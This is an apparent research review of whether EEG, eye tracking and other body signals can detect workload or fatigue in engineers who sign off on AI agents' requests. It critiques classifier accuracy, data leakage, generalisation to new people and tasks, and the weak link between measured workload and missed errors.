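Under good laboratory conditions, a classifier can distinguish an easy task from a hard one with about 90% accuracy. Most of that accuracy usually comes from EEG, and adding other sensors tends to raise it by a few percentage points at most. Both results depend heavily on the task and on how the researchers scored the classifier.

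### Two standard tasks

The n-back task can use letters instead of positions, and the person says whether each one is a target. In the sequence K, T, K, K, X, K, the fourth letter is a target in the 1-back, and the third and sixth are targets in the 2-back. In the 0-back, the target is always X, so only the fifth letter counts. The 2-back is hard because the person has to keep the last two letters in mind and update them every few seconds.

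In *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures*, Hogervorst, Brouwer and van Erp (2014) showed each letter for half a second, with two seconds between letters, and people pressed one of two keys for each letter. What people saw and how often they pressed were the same in every version of the task. This makes the task suitable for workload research, because differences in the signals should come from mental effort. People found the 2-back harder than the 0-back. They got 90% of letters right instead of 96%, took 730 ms to answer instead of 560 ms, and rated their effort at 55 instead of 31 on a scale from 0 to 150.

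NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery imitates the work of a pilot who has to attend to several things at once. *WAUC* (Albuquerque, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) had 48 people do three of the battery's four tasks at the same time. They watched four sliders and reported any that drifted from the centre, used a joystick to keep a moving target inside a square, and ran pumps to hold two draining fuel tanks near 2,500 units. In the hard version, the sliders and the target moved faster and the pumps failed more often.

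This is closer to the work of an engineer who supervises several AI agents than the n-back is. But the hard version also makes people move their eyes and hands more, and a classifier may pick up those movements. A harder setting also doesn't always make people perform worse. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of research with the battery, lists one experiment in which the EEG changed but tracking error, response time and accuracy stayed the same.

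### How difficulty levels become an accuracy

The versions of the task supply the labels, or classes. After training on some stretches of recording, the classifier names the class of others, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. With two equally common classes, guessing gets 50%, and with three it gets 33.3%, so the same accuracy is more impressive with three. One way to compare such results is to calculate how far a classifier has come from guessing towards perfection:

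(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, 86% with two classes is 0.72, and 62% with three is 0.43.

In a small test, a classifier can also score well by luck. Hogervorst and colleagues tested 14 people on four two-minute blocks each, 56 blocks in all, and calculated that a classifier that only guessed would still reach 61% accuracy about one time in twenty.

### Which single signal works best

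Hogervorst and colleagues recorded EEG from seven electrodes, along with skin conductance, breathing, ECG, pupil size and blinks. For each person, they trained a separate classifier on the first three sessions to tell the 0-back task from the 2-back, then tested it on the fourth. This is reasonably close to real use, where a monitor has to classify data recorded after its training. Accuracy was 86% with EEG, 75% with the eye measures, 70% with breathing, 63% with skin conductance and 61% with ECG, the last barely better than chance. A single electrode over the parietal area did as well as all seven.

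Some of the EEG information would be hard to get in an office. One set of features was the average voltage during the second after each letter, which requires dozens of similar events at known times, and the engineer's screen doesn't supply these. However, alpha power from the seven electrodes did about as well, and calculating it doesn't require the timing of events.

*Multisubject “Learning” for Mental Workload Classification* (Liu, Ayaz and Shewokis, 2017) tested whether a classifier could tell from 45 seconds of data which of three tasks a person was doing: the 0-back, 2-back or 3-back. The study had 21 participants. With 39 minutes of training data from the same person, the classifier was right 62.3% of the time using EEG, 51.9% using fNIRS to measure blood oxygen in the forehead, and 41.8% using heart and breathing measures together. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

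Gkikas and colleagues tested their network on people whose recordings it had not trained on, which is harder still. Averaged over the abstract puzzles, the arithmetic, the video game and a pooled test of all three, its two-class accuracy was 67.2% with EEG alone, 64.5% with breathing alone and 58.2% with ECG alone. Breathing also did better than heart signals in Hogervorst's experiment and in the WAUC recordings. It may deserve more attention than it gets, at least for reviewers who don't talk while they work.

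The main exception to EEG's lead comes from simulated driving. In *Investigating Methods for Cognitive Workload Estimation for Assistive Robots*, Aygun, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared plain driving with driving while answering questions, and with driving while both answering questions and braking. They had 348 usable samples from 43 people, each with 2.5 seconds of eye and EEG data. Pupils widened by around 10% when drivers had to answer a question, and by around 15% when they also had to brake for a car. The best eye-only classifier told two workload levels apart 80.5% of the time, and pupil size outperformed every other signal.

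The short samples may partly explain this. Pupils respond within a second or two, whereas EEG power varies a lot from moment to moment and is steadier when averaged over minutes. Approvals often take only seconds, which favours eye tracking, provided the screen's brightness stays constant.

### Signals that change with workload but identify it poorly

The poor results for heart measures seem at odds with the reviews. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) covered 91 studies and 78 measures. Heart and circulation measures had a statistically significant link with workload 76% of the time, compared with 73% for EEG and 67% for eye movements, but no measure worked in every kind of task.

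The two findings are compatible because a significant link describes averages. Suppose the engineer's heart rate averages 70 beats a minute during easy reviews and 72 during hard ones, with a standard deviation of 4 in each case. With a hundred readings of each kind, the difference would be clearly statistically significant. But a monitor that labelled every reading above 71 "hard" and the rest "easy" would be right only 60% of the time.

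In Liu and colleagues' experiment, heart rate, breathing rate, depth of breathing and two measures of heart rate variability all differed significantly between the 0-back task and the harder versions. Yet classification using all five measures together was correct for only 41.8% of the blocks. A significant difference alone is therefore little evidence of whether a state monitor would work.

*Mental workload assessment by monitoring brain, heart, and eye* (Mark, Curtin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these studies and shows how weakly task difficulty can affect the measurements. Over four weekly sessions, 23 people did six short tasks while being recorded by six kinds of sensor: EEG, fNIRS, two for the heart and two for the eyes. The researchers tested which measures changed between the easy and hard versions of the tasks, and which changed from one session to the next. They didn't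 train a classifier, so there is no accuracy to report.

In the working-memory task, people saw five or seven targets on a radar-like display and then clicked where the targets had been. They were clearly less accurate with seven. After correction for the large number of tests, none of the 288 EEG measures differed between five targets and seven, while 214 of them differed between sessions. Of the 320 fNIRS measures, 22 changed with difficulty, but no heart or eye measure did. In a task where people had to stop themselves from pressing a key, 19 EEG measures changed with difficulty. A change in difficulty that clearly affects people's accuracy can therefore have almost no effect on their body signals, and the signals it does affect vary from task to task.

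Mark and colleagues also report that EEG and fNIRS accounted for over 90% of the variation across all their measures, and take this as support for using the two together. This support is weak because EEG and fNIRS supplied 384 of the 413 measures in that analysis (93%), so they would have accounted for about that much of the variation even if they were no more informative than the other measures.

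### Whether combining signals helps

Combining signals should make it possible to recognise workload more accurately than with one signal alone. EEG mostly reflects thinking, while the heart, skin and breathing reflect arousal and the body's use of energy. If two sensors make different mistakes, each can correct some of the other's. The table compares the best single signal in each experiment with a combination.

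| Experiment | Classes | Best single signal | Combination | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogervorst and colleagues | 2 | EEG, 86% | EEG and eyes, just over 90% | About +4 points, not significant |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | EEG, 62.3% | EEG and fNIRS, 64.0% | +1.7 points, significant |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | EEG, 62.3% | EEG, heart and breathing, 62.2% | −0.1 points |
| Aygun and colleagues | 2 | Eyes, 80.5% | Eyes and EEG, 77.1% | −3.4 points |
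| Gkikas and colleagues | 2 | EEG, 67.2% | All five signals, 67.6% | +0.4 points |

The largest gain, in Hogervorst and colleagues' experiment, is about three more blocks out of 56. Liu and colleagues' gain from fNIRS is smaller, at less than two points, and requires a second device on the head. It is more trustworthy, though, because it appeared consistently across their participants and with every amount of training data they tried. They suspect that the gain would be larger with sensors over the whole head, since a band on the forehead misses much of the cortex. Hasan Ayaz, one of Liu's two colleagues on the study, had a minor share in the company that makes the fNIRS device.

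Gkikas and colleagues ran the most thorough test, trying every combination of five signals. Of the fifteen combinations that added other signals to EEG, fourteen had a lower average accuracy than EEG alone, and only the full set of five had a higher one. Its lead came entirely from the abstract puzzles, where accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.4%. On the arithmetic, the game and the pooled tasks, the five signals did slightly worse than EEG. With only 11 participants and so many combinations, the best result is probably partly due to luck.

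Earlier studies also suggest, with some exceptions, that combining EEG with other signals adds little. Hogervorst and colleagues cite a study of simulated remote piloting in which a classifier scored only about two points lower using EEG alone. Aygun and colleagues mention a review in which four of six studies found no benefit from combining EEG with eye tracking, but they also cite an experiment in which adding pupil size to EEG improved accuracy.

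Adding signals can make classification worse because every feature brings noise as well as information, and the classifier has to learn from limited data which features are useful. Some signals also contribute far more features than others. Hogervorst and colleagues had 966 EEG features but only one each for measures such as heart rate and pupil size, and they worried that the EEG features would overwhelm the others. They therefore tried decision-level fusion, but it brought no significant improvement either. In the driving experiment, the combined classifier got 32 numbers from the EEG and two from the pupil, so the pupil, which was the better signal, made up a small part of its input.

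The results from the WAUC dataset seem very different. Albuquerque and colleagues had people do the task battery on an exercise bike or a treadmill, at three levels of physical activity, and recorded them with a wireless EEG headset, a chest strap and a wristband. They scored their classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hard stretch a higher score than a randomly chosen easy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.868 with EEG alone and 0.995 when they added skin temperature, skin conductance and the pulse at the wrist.

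Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that using several signals may be the key to a reliable system. This is doubtful, partly because the combined classifier used averages over 60 seconds, while the EEG classifier had only 4 seconds and the wristband classifiers 30. Longer averages are steadier, so some of the improvement may come from the averaging rather than from combining signals.

The other, more serious problem is how the researchers split the data. They shuffled the recordings of all 48 people, trained on four-fifths of the recordings and tested on the rest, so minutes from the same session ended up in both the training and the test data. Because each ten-minute session had a single difficulty level, a classifier could score well by identifying the session and applying the label learned for it, without detecting workload.

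The results for skin temperature suggest that the classifiers were recognising sessions rather than workload. Skin temperature drifts slowly and is not an obvious sign of mental effort, yet classifiers trained on one person at a time scored 0.846 with it when there was no exercise. In that condition each person had one easy session and one hard one, so any slow drift between them could separate the two. When the researchers pooled all six of a person's sessions, the score fell to 0.632. When tested on people left out of the training data, the combined classifier scored 0.463, no better than guessing. More sensors make a session easier to recognise, so the jump from 0.868 to 0.995 is poor evidence that fusion improves the recognition of workload.

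The choice of software can matter more than the choice of sensors. In *FOCUS*, Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller network on EEG alone, from the same 11 people Gkikas and colleagues had studied. It got 74.8% right on the pooled tasks, against 62.9% for the network that used all five signals. The puzzles were again the exception, with the smaller network getting 67.4% right and the five-signal network 72.4%.

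However, the small network's figures are somewhat inflated. Kyprakis and colleagues trained it on the same data 190 times over and reported, for each test person, the highest accuracy it reached at any point. An employer couldn't choose when to stop training this way, because that requires already knowing the right answers.

For a state monitor, a second sensor is probably more useful as a replacement for the first than as an addition to it, because few engineers would wear an EEG cap all afternoon. In Hogervorst and colleagues' experiment, a camera under the screen would have been 11 points less accurate than the cap, while using both would have been four points more accurate than the cap alone. Even so, the camera alone may be a better choice than the two together.

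### What a high accuracy establishes

High accuracy in these experiments usually shows that a classifier can distinguish two difficulty levels in one task and one setting, often after training on data from the same person. Accuracy tends to fall on new people, new days and new tasks. Researchers also choose levels that are far apart and make them equally common, whereas real work includes everything in between and overload may be rare.

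Suppose the engineer is overloaded in 10 out of 100 two-minute stretches, and a monitor correctly classifies 86% of the overloaded stretches and 86% of the normal ones. It will catch about 9 of the 10 overloaded stretches but also raise false alarms in about 13 of the 90 normal ones, so most of its warnings will be wrong. This makes the warnings much less useful than in the laboratory, even though the monitor's accuracy is the same.

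The classifier may also not be recognising effort, since its labels describe the task rather than how hard the person is working. Kyprakis and colleagues show that their difficulty levels worked as intended by citing earlier results, in which people's workload ratings differed significantly between the easy and hard versions of the puzzles and the arithmetic. They cite no such difference for the game, yet their network did best on it, at 76.1%. The network may have detected effort that people didn't notice or report, or just the way they moved.

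These experiments largely leave out fatigue. The closest test is the vigilance task in Mark and colleagues' study, where people watched a stream of shapes for five minutes and pressed a key for the one in sixteen that was a target. Mark and colleagues called the first half low workload and the second half high workload. Seven of the eight eye-tracking measures differed between the halves, including pupil size and how long people looked at one spot. That is encouraging for eye tracking, but five minutes is much shorter than an afternoon of approvals, and comparing the halves can't separate tiredness from other changes over time.

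The most important limitation for sign-off is that the experimenters worked hard to keep participants trying. Hogervorst and colleagues left out the 3-back because many people find it too difficult and give up. They told participants to persist even if the 2-back seemed impossible, and played a tone after every answer, partly because participants would know that the experimenter could hear their mistakes. These precautions are sensible in a study of mental effort, but they mean that the "high workload" recordings come from people who were concentrating and still got nine letters in ten right. The recordings include no examples of an engineer who has stopped reading the requests and is just pressing approve, so the designers of a classifier trained on them can't know in advance whether it would score her as overloaded, relaxed or somewhere in between.

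## Accuracy on new people, new days and new tasks

A state monitor is useful to a company only if it works on people, days and kinds of work that its designers never recorded. A classifier can reach 90% accuracy on a single laboratory task, but researchers who test under these new conditions get much lower figures. With two workload levels, accuracy on a new person is often between 65% and 75%, and on a new task it can drop to chance. The gap exists partly because people, days and tasks differ, and partly because many of the high figures were inflated by testing on data that closely resembled the training data.

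### How random splitting inflates accuracy

*Cross-Subject Statistical Shift Estimation for Generalized Electroencephalography-based Mental Workload Assessment* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier, smaller experiment by the group behind the WAUC recordings that shows the problem. The group recorded EEG from nine people as they did the Multi-Attribute Task Battery on a treadmill, in one ten-minute session at low workload and one at high workload. They cut each session into four-second windows starting one second apart, which gave about 600 windows per session. Consecutive windows therefore share three of their four seconds.

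If a designer shuffles these windows, trains on nine-tenths of them and tests on the rest, the chance that both of a test window's neighbours are also in the test data is about 1 in 100. So about 99% of the test windows share three-quarters of their signal with a labelled window from the training data, and the classifier can do well by matching near-copies. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the training. Albuquerque and colleagues' classifier was 97.6% accurate on randomly withheld windows from people it had trained on, but averaged 64.9% on a person it had not trained on.

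Windows that share no data can still leak, because the signals drift. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the causes: a nervous participant relaxes, a drowsy one gets drowsier, an electrode shifts a little, or a participant with tired eyes squints, which adds muscle noise. (A pBCI, or passive brain-computer interface, estimates a user's state from brain signals.) Two windows from the same few minutes therefore look alike whatever the person was doing, so a classifier can identify when a window was recorded instead of the workload, as it could identify sessions in the WAUC recordings.

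Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect on three n-back datasets with 74 people in all, using non-overlapping two-second windows. They arranged each person's recording into three blocks, each containing every difficulty level, and tried four ways of splitting it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Way of splitting | Most flexible classifier | Simplest classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled windows | 85.2% | 66.0% |
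| Ten consecutive segments that ignore the blocks | 81.8% | 65.0% |
| One whole block held out | 69.8% | 61.7% |
| Training on the first block, testing on the later two | 65.9% | 59.4% |

The most flexible classifier, the one best able to fit its training data, lost almost 20 points between the first test and the last. It led its closest rival by more than ten points on shuffled windows, but the two were level in the chronological test. A company that compared monitors by their accuracy on shuffled windows could end up paying for a classifier that is good at memorising a recording.

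In *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, White and Power (2023) used EEG from 15 people who had watched negative, neutral and positive film clips. For each pair of categories, they swapped the labels on half the clips, so that the labels no longer meant anything and accuracy should have been 50%. When they randomly split one-second samples into training and test sets, a classifier still reached 92.1% accuracy on negative versus neutral clips, compared with 90.9% with the true labels.

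Holding out whole trials can instead make accuracy look too low. White and Power also had 12 people read, listen to a text or rest, in trials of 5, 15 or 60 seconds. The five-second trials came in random order and supplied one sample each, so they gave a reference accuracy free of leakage. When the true difference between states was small and the trials were long, random splitting usually overestimated accuracy by 8 to 12 points, and holding out whole trials usually underestimated it by 6 to 11 points. The strictest workload tests may therefore somewhat understate how different two states are. But as White and Power point out, they are closer to the conditions a live monitor would face.

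Leakage can also happen before the split. In *Don't Push the Button!*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) warn against selecting features on the whole dataset, because the test data then influence the classifier. They mention a prominent study whose model for predicting suicidal thoughts in young people had no predictive power once researchers corrected this mistake. Readers of workload papers often can't check for such errors. In a review that Schroeder and colleagues cite, 93% of studies named their validation method, but only 25% explained in detail how they split the data.

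### Holding out a block, a session, a person or a task

A fair test holds out from training whatever will be new when the monitor is in use. Researchers commonly use four designs, each to answer a different question about the engineer.

- Holding out a block: would a monitor that learned from her morning still work in the afternoon?
- Holding out a session: would it work next week, after she has taken off the sensors and put them back on?
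- Holding out a person: would it work on a colleague who has just joined the team? Researchers usually repeat this test until they have left out each person once, and call it leave-one-subject-out.
- Holding out a task: would a monitor trained on the n-back work while she reviews an agent's requests?

*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep learning methods, calls random splitting of pooled recordings "fundamentally flawed" for clinical use because it does not simulate a new user. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with simulated EEG from 30 people, with 20 samples each, so the data have 600 rows but only 30 independent cases. Random splitting gives an accuracy of 97%, which is a fair estimate of how the classifier would do on more samples from largely the same people, but not of how it would do on someone new.

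Published research covers these designs unevenly. *Systematic Review of Experimental Paradigms and Deep Neural Networks* (KN and Gupta, 2023) examined 64 articles on detecting workload from EEG with deep learning. About 27% built models for one person at a time, 10% tested across sessions, 58% across people and 4% (two or three articles) across tasks. The 58% is less reassuring than it seems because most of the studies pooled people and sessions under what KN and Gupta call "simplistic assumptions", without allowing for the statistical differences between them.

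KN and Gupta still conclude that deep networks generalise well enough across people and tasks if the training data are varied enough. This goes beyond their evidence, which is mainly that some studies have tried to generalise this way.

### How far accuracy falls

Accuracy on new people varies widely from person to person. Albuquerque and colleagues raised their accuracy from 64.9% to 70.8% by rescaling each person's features to that person's own average and spread, but the classifier was then right 96.8% of the time for one participant and 50.8% for another. Kyprakis and colleagues' figure of 74.8%, which is somewhat inflated, had a standard deviation of 10.5 points between people. Such a monitor would probably be close to guessing for some of a company's reviewers, and the company couldn't tell which ones without labelled recordings.

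False alarms also become far more common. In the earlier example, where the engineer is overloaded in 10 of 100 stretches, a monitor with 65% accuracy would catch six or seven of them and raise about 31 false alarms, so five out of six warnings would be wrong.

Differences between people may not explain the whole drop from 97.6% to 64.9%. In *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, Wang, Li and colleagues found that when each person carried a single label, such as ill or healthy, leaving people out of the training data cut the F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) by 30 to 50 points. When each person supplied samples of every class, such as imagining moving their hands and imagining moving their feet, the cut was less than two points. EEG is so distinctive that a network could identify which of 50 people a sample came from with an F1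 score of 98.6%, so in the first kind of study, a network already trained on the same people only had to recognise the patient.

Workload experiments look like the second kind, because everyone does both the easy and the hard version. But each session or block often has only one label, so a classifier can recognise the session just as it would recognise a patient. Much of the drop in the treadmill experiment therefore probably came from removing this leakage. If so, training on a reviewer's own data may help less than a comparison of 97.6% with 64.9% suggests. Schroeder and colleagues' chronological results, all from classifiers trained on the same person, are no better than many results on new people. Longer samples may do better, since Hogervorst and colleagues' 86% came from whole two-minute blocks.

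The clearest evidence on new days comes from a public competition, reported by Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022) in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*. Fifteen people did the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at three difficulty levels on three days, each a week apart. Competitors received labelled EEG from the first two days and had to classify two-second windows from the third. The winning team got 54.3% right, against 33% for guessing. On the scale from guessing (0) to perfection (1), this is 0.31, compared with 0.43 for Liu and colleagues' EEG classifier. Three of the ten valid entries did no better than guessing. All three used large neural networks that had performed very well in their teams' own tests across the first two days.

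The winning score could be improved. No team used the unlabelled recordings from the third day to adjust its classifier or drew on data from the other participants. A real monitor could also average 30 two-second windows into a one-minute score. This would reduce random errors, but not an error that lasts all day, such as one caused by a cap that sits a centimetre too far back.

Classifying workload on new tasks can be even harder. In *Adaptive training using an artificial neural network and EEG metrics*, Baldwin and Penaranda (2012) had people do three working-memory tasks at two difficulty levels. The networks' average accuracy was 87.1% when they were trained and tested on the same task, but 44.8% when they were tested on a different one. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, because the networks consistently misclassified certain tasks in some people.

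Suppose, for example, that the engineer's theta power is 5 in an easy memory task and 8 in a hard one, and a monitor learns to label everything above 6.5 "hard". If her theta is 9 during easy reviews and 12 during hard ones, the monitor labels them all hard and is right half the time. If her theta instead falls from 8 to 5 as the reviews get harder, the monitor labels every review incorrectly.

Including the target task in the training data largely solved the problem. Baldwin and Penaranda's networks were 85.3% accurate when trained on a mixture of tasks that included the test task. *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern without EEG. Its 83 participants did an n-back task and either drove in a simulator or played one of two video games, all with the same recording equipment. The AUC (0.5 for guessing) reached 0.87 with all signals combined and 0.83 with eye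 tracking alone. It was 0.74 with facial movements and 0.62 with signals such as heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. When Oppelt and colleagues left the target application out of the training data, the classifier's performance collapsed in some applications.

Other findings are more hopeful. Kyprakis and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which an estimator trained on a working-memory task also worked on a simulated multi-attribute task. *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface* (Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method based on frontal theta for estimating workload across different tasks, but describes earlier attempts as only partially successful.

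### Why classifiers fail to transfer

Albuquerque and colleagues distinguish two effects of differences in people's anatomy and patterns of brain activity. In a marginal shift, one person's readings lie in a different range from another's. For example, the engineer's theta averages 6 and her colleague's averages 9. In a conditional shift, the same reading goes with different workloads in different people, for example because alpha falls when the engineer concentrates but rises when her colleague does. Rescaling each person's readings can correct a marginal shift but doesn't reliably correct a conditional one. For one participant in the treadmill experiment, rescaling made the mismatch worse and lowered accuracy by ten points.

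Oppelt and colleagues note that experience, such as years of driving or hours of play, also changes how much load the same task imposes. A script that is hard for a new employee may be routine for the person who maintains the system, so one difficulty label won't suit both.

The electrodes go back in slightly different places each day and make better or worse contact. The wearer's sleep and caffeine intake also vary.

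Classifiers also learn differences between the easy and hard conditions other than effort. In the competition, people at the easy level tracked a target and watched gauges. The medium level added a fuel system to manage, and the hard level added radio messages and a faster target. People at the hard level had to look at more of the screen, move their hands more and listen to speech, so a classifier could tell the levels apart without detecting effort. Roy and colleagues removed eye and muscle signals from the EEG to reduce this risk, but brain activity from hearing speech and moving the hands remained. These cues are useless or misleading on a task with a different layout.

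This may be a particular problem for eye tracking, because where people look depends on what is on the screen. Its strong results in *REVELIO* might partly reflect the layout and pace of the games. A monitor for engineers would have to keep working whenever a software company redesigns its prompts.

### What the remedies would cost

Personal calibration means recording each reviewer at known workload levels and training the model on those recordings. The chronological test in the table imitates a short calibration, with about two to five minutes at each level, and produced accuracies between 59% and 66%. Doubling the training data added two to four points, which was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues used 39 minutes per person, which would add up to 13 hours for a team of 20 reviewers. The competition suggests that recordings from earlier weeks may not be enough, and repeating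 the calibration every day would take the working hours of more than one and a half full-time reviewers.

A short recording at rest is much easier to collect, but it did not help in the treadmill experiment. Average accuracy on new people was 64.9% with no adjustment, 63.7% after adjusting to a baseline recorded with eyes closed, and 60.0% after adjusting to a baseline recorded while walking without a task. The rescaling that did help used each person's whole recording, half of it at low workload and half at high. A live monitor may not get such an even mix. If the engineer is overloaded all afternoon and the monitor rescales her readings to her afternoon average, overload will look normal.

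Domain adaptation methods adjust a classifier to a new person or day, often using unlabelled recordings. Reviewers would have to do very little, but the company would need specialists to build and check the system, and it would have to store recordings from every reviewer. Apicella and colleagues explain that a designer may legitimately use unlabelled test data when the classifier only has to label a fixed, known set of cases. A company could therefore score an afternoon's approvals once the afternoon was over, but a method that needs the complete recording can't warn the engineer at 3:40.

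Other methods try to make a classifier robust without any data from the new setting. Oppelt and colleagues cite a recent benchmark in which such methods did only marginally better than ordinary training with pooled data across several kinds of signal. Most of that evidence is about recognising people's actions rather than their workload.

The newest remedy is to pretrain a large model on many EEG recordings from different sources, then adapt it to a particular use. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, compared 30 such models with 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks. The pretrained models did better on most tasks, and more pretraining data helped, although larger models were not consistently better. Pretraining had a larger and more consistent advantage over training the same network from scratch when there were more labelled recordings from the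 task, but a review team would have few.

Pretrained models also tend to need retraining for each use. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most beat two conventional networks after full retraining on the new task. Only five beat the better conventional network when the researchers kept the pretrained part fixed and trained just a simple classifier on top, which is the cheap option a company might hope to buy ready-made.

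Even telling mental arithmetic from rest, a seemingly easy distinction, can be difficult. In *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026), four conventional networks trained on this task had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 51% to 64%. The paper's pretrained model separated the two states better when its developers kept it fixed, but retraining it brought no consistent gain.

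### Review work has no known difficulty level

Including the target task in the training data worked best in the cross-task experiments, so a monitor for reviewers should probably be trained on recordings of review. These recordings are hard to label. The experimenter in an n-back task knows that the 2-back is harder than the 0-back, but nobody knows in advance how hard an agent's next request will be. A one-line command that changes access rights can take more thought than a 200-line script, depending on what the reviewer already knows.

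Public data don't fill the gap. *Open multi-session and multi-task EEG cognitive Dataset* (Hinss, Jahanpour and colleagues, 2023) provides over 100 hours of EEG from 29 people who did four tasks in three sessions each. It is useful for testing transfer between days and tasks. However, the tasks are the n-back, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a reaction-time test and a test of ignoring distracting symbols, and none of them involves reading a document and deciding whether it is acceptable.

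A company could make its own calibration set. Several engineers might rate 40 past requests as easy or hard, then have each reviewer work through them while wearing the sensors. At a minute per request, recording would take 40 minutes. Preparation would take much longer, because the easy and hard requests would have to match in length, layout and number of clicks, or the classifier would learn those differences instead of difficulty. Each reviewer could also use a request only once, because she would remember the answer the second time. The set would go out of date as the agent, the code and her own knowledge changed.

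Varied material also makes the scores harder to interpret. The engineer may go from a shell command to a page of prose to a table of test results within two minutes, and each produces different eye movements and brain activity. In White and Power's experiment, EEG distinguished silent reading from rest about 88% to 95% of the time, even in the five-second trials without leakage. A score may therefore rise during long requests only because there is more text to read.

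For sign-off, though, a monitor that detected whether the engineer was reading at all might be more useful than one that measured difficulty. The experiment does not yet show that such a monitor would work. Its participants rested by looking at a cross on a blank screen, whereas an engineer who has stopped paying attention may still run her eyes over every line before approving. The classifier was also trained on the same people in the same session.

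## Whether measured workload or fatigue predicts missed errors

Even perfect measurements of workload and fatigue would be of little use if reviewers caught as many errors in a bad state as in a good one. Researchers seldom test whether a reviewer's state predicts missed errors. *A Systematic Literature Review of Operator State Detection using Physiological Measures* (Duffy and Feltman, 2022), written for the US Army, covered 32 studies, 16 of them on workload. Most of the 16 tested only whether signals differed between easier and harder conditions. Three also compared the signals with performance or with people's own ratings.

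In existing studies, workload scores predict missed targets only weakly, and in monitoring tasks higher scores can accompany better detection. Signs of wandering attention seem more promising, though most of the evidence is based on averages over many misses.

### Workload measures disagree with one another

In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015), 150 people operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in four scenarios. They had to spot threats, notice changes on a map, or do both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, ECG, eye movements, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and the speed of blood flow in the brain's arteries, measured with ultrasound. Participants also rated their workload.

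Several of these measures changed with the demands of the task, and each was reliable, in that people with a high reading in one scenario tended to have high readings in the others. But the measures were largely independent of one another, and correlations between the ratings and the body signals hardly exceeded chance levels. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014) reports a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together. Each group came from a single type of sensor, and no general workload factor appeared.

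People whose heart signals show a high workload don't tend to show it in their brain and eye signals as well, which suggests that workload isn't a single quantity. A company could therefore send different engineers home depending on whether it bought chest straps or EEG headsets. This also helps explain why combining sensors adds so little in the laboratory, since averaging reduces error when sensors measure the same thing, and these may be measuring different things.

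One partial exception was that each person's changes in heart rate variability and frontal cortex blood oxygen between low and high workload seemed to form a common effort factor. Changes within a person may therefore be more consistent than differences between people, which is a reason to give every reviewer a personal baseline.

*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) suggests that designers can use whatever measure predicts the outcome that matters, without settling which sensor captures "real" workload. For sign-off on AI outputs, this would mean training the monitor to predict missed errors instead of task difficulty.

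### High workload doesn't reliably mean more misses

The same paper gathers ten comparisons between NASA-TLX workload ratings and performance on demanding tasks. Only four showed, as expected, that people who reported more workload did significantly worse. The table gives the correlations between workload ratings and detection for the tasks most like review. A negative number means people with higher ratings detected less.

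| Task | People | Overall workload | Rating of own performance as poor | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36-minute sensory watch | 187 | −0.12 | −0.37 | +0.24 |
| 36-minute cognitive watch | 101 | −0.31 | −0.45 | +0.32 |
| 12-minute sensory watch | 342 | −0.01 | −0.42 | +0.23 |
| Ground vehicle, map changes | 150 | −0.23 | −0.23 | +0.01 |

Even the strongest correlation with overall workload, −0.31, accounts for only about 10% of the differences between people. In the three watches, people who said they had tried harder also detected more. The overall score combines effort with signs of worse detection, such as frustration and time pressure, so they partly cancel out. People's ratings of how badly they had done predicted detection better, but an engineer whose employer asks for this rating has an obvious reason to rate herself generously.

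Body signals add some information to such ratings. In the ground-vehicle experiment, four questionnaire measures and three body measures together accounted for 40% of the variation between people in how well they detected map changes. Of those 40 percentage points, 8 came only from the body measures and 20 only from the questionnaires. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, so they would probably be lower for new people. No body measure was related to how well people detected threats.

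Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews classify the ways in which workload and performance can relate as associations, insensitivities and dissociations.

- In an association, performance gets worse as workload rises, as it did for map changes.
- In an insensitivity, one changes and the other doesn't. The engineer may keep her catch rate steady on a hard afternoon by trying harder. Or her workload may fall without any improvement in her checking, because the screen never shows the line that sends off the passwords.
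- In a dissociation, the two move in the opposite way to what one would expect. Matthews and colleagues mention absorbing, game-like tasks in which harder conditions raised both workload and performance, apparently because people enjoyed the challenge.

Body signals can also change in the opposite direction from usual when a task gets harder. Matthews and colleagues cite experiments in which harder conditions raised heart rate variability and lowered beta power.

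Dissociation is a particular problem for a state monitor. If the engineer finds something odd in a script and spends three minutes tracing what it does, her workload rises because she is checking properly. A monitor that treats high workload as a warning would flag one of her best decisions of the day, but not the twenty approvals she clicked through beforehand.

### Three ways a catch rate can fall

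A falling catch rate can have different causes, and signal detection theory gives a way to tell some of them apart. In its terms, the engineer refuses a request when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between her average suspicion of bad requests and of harmless ones, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of bad requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

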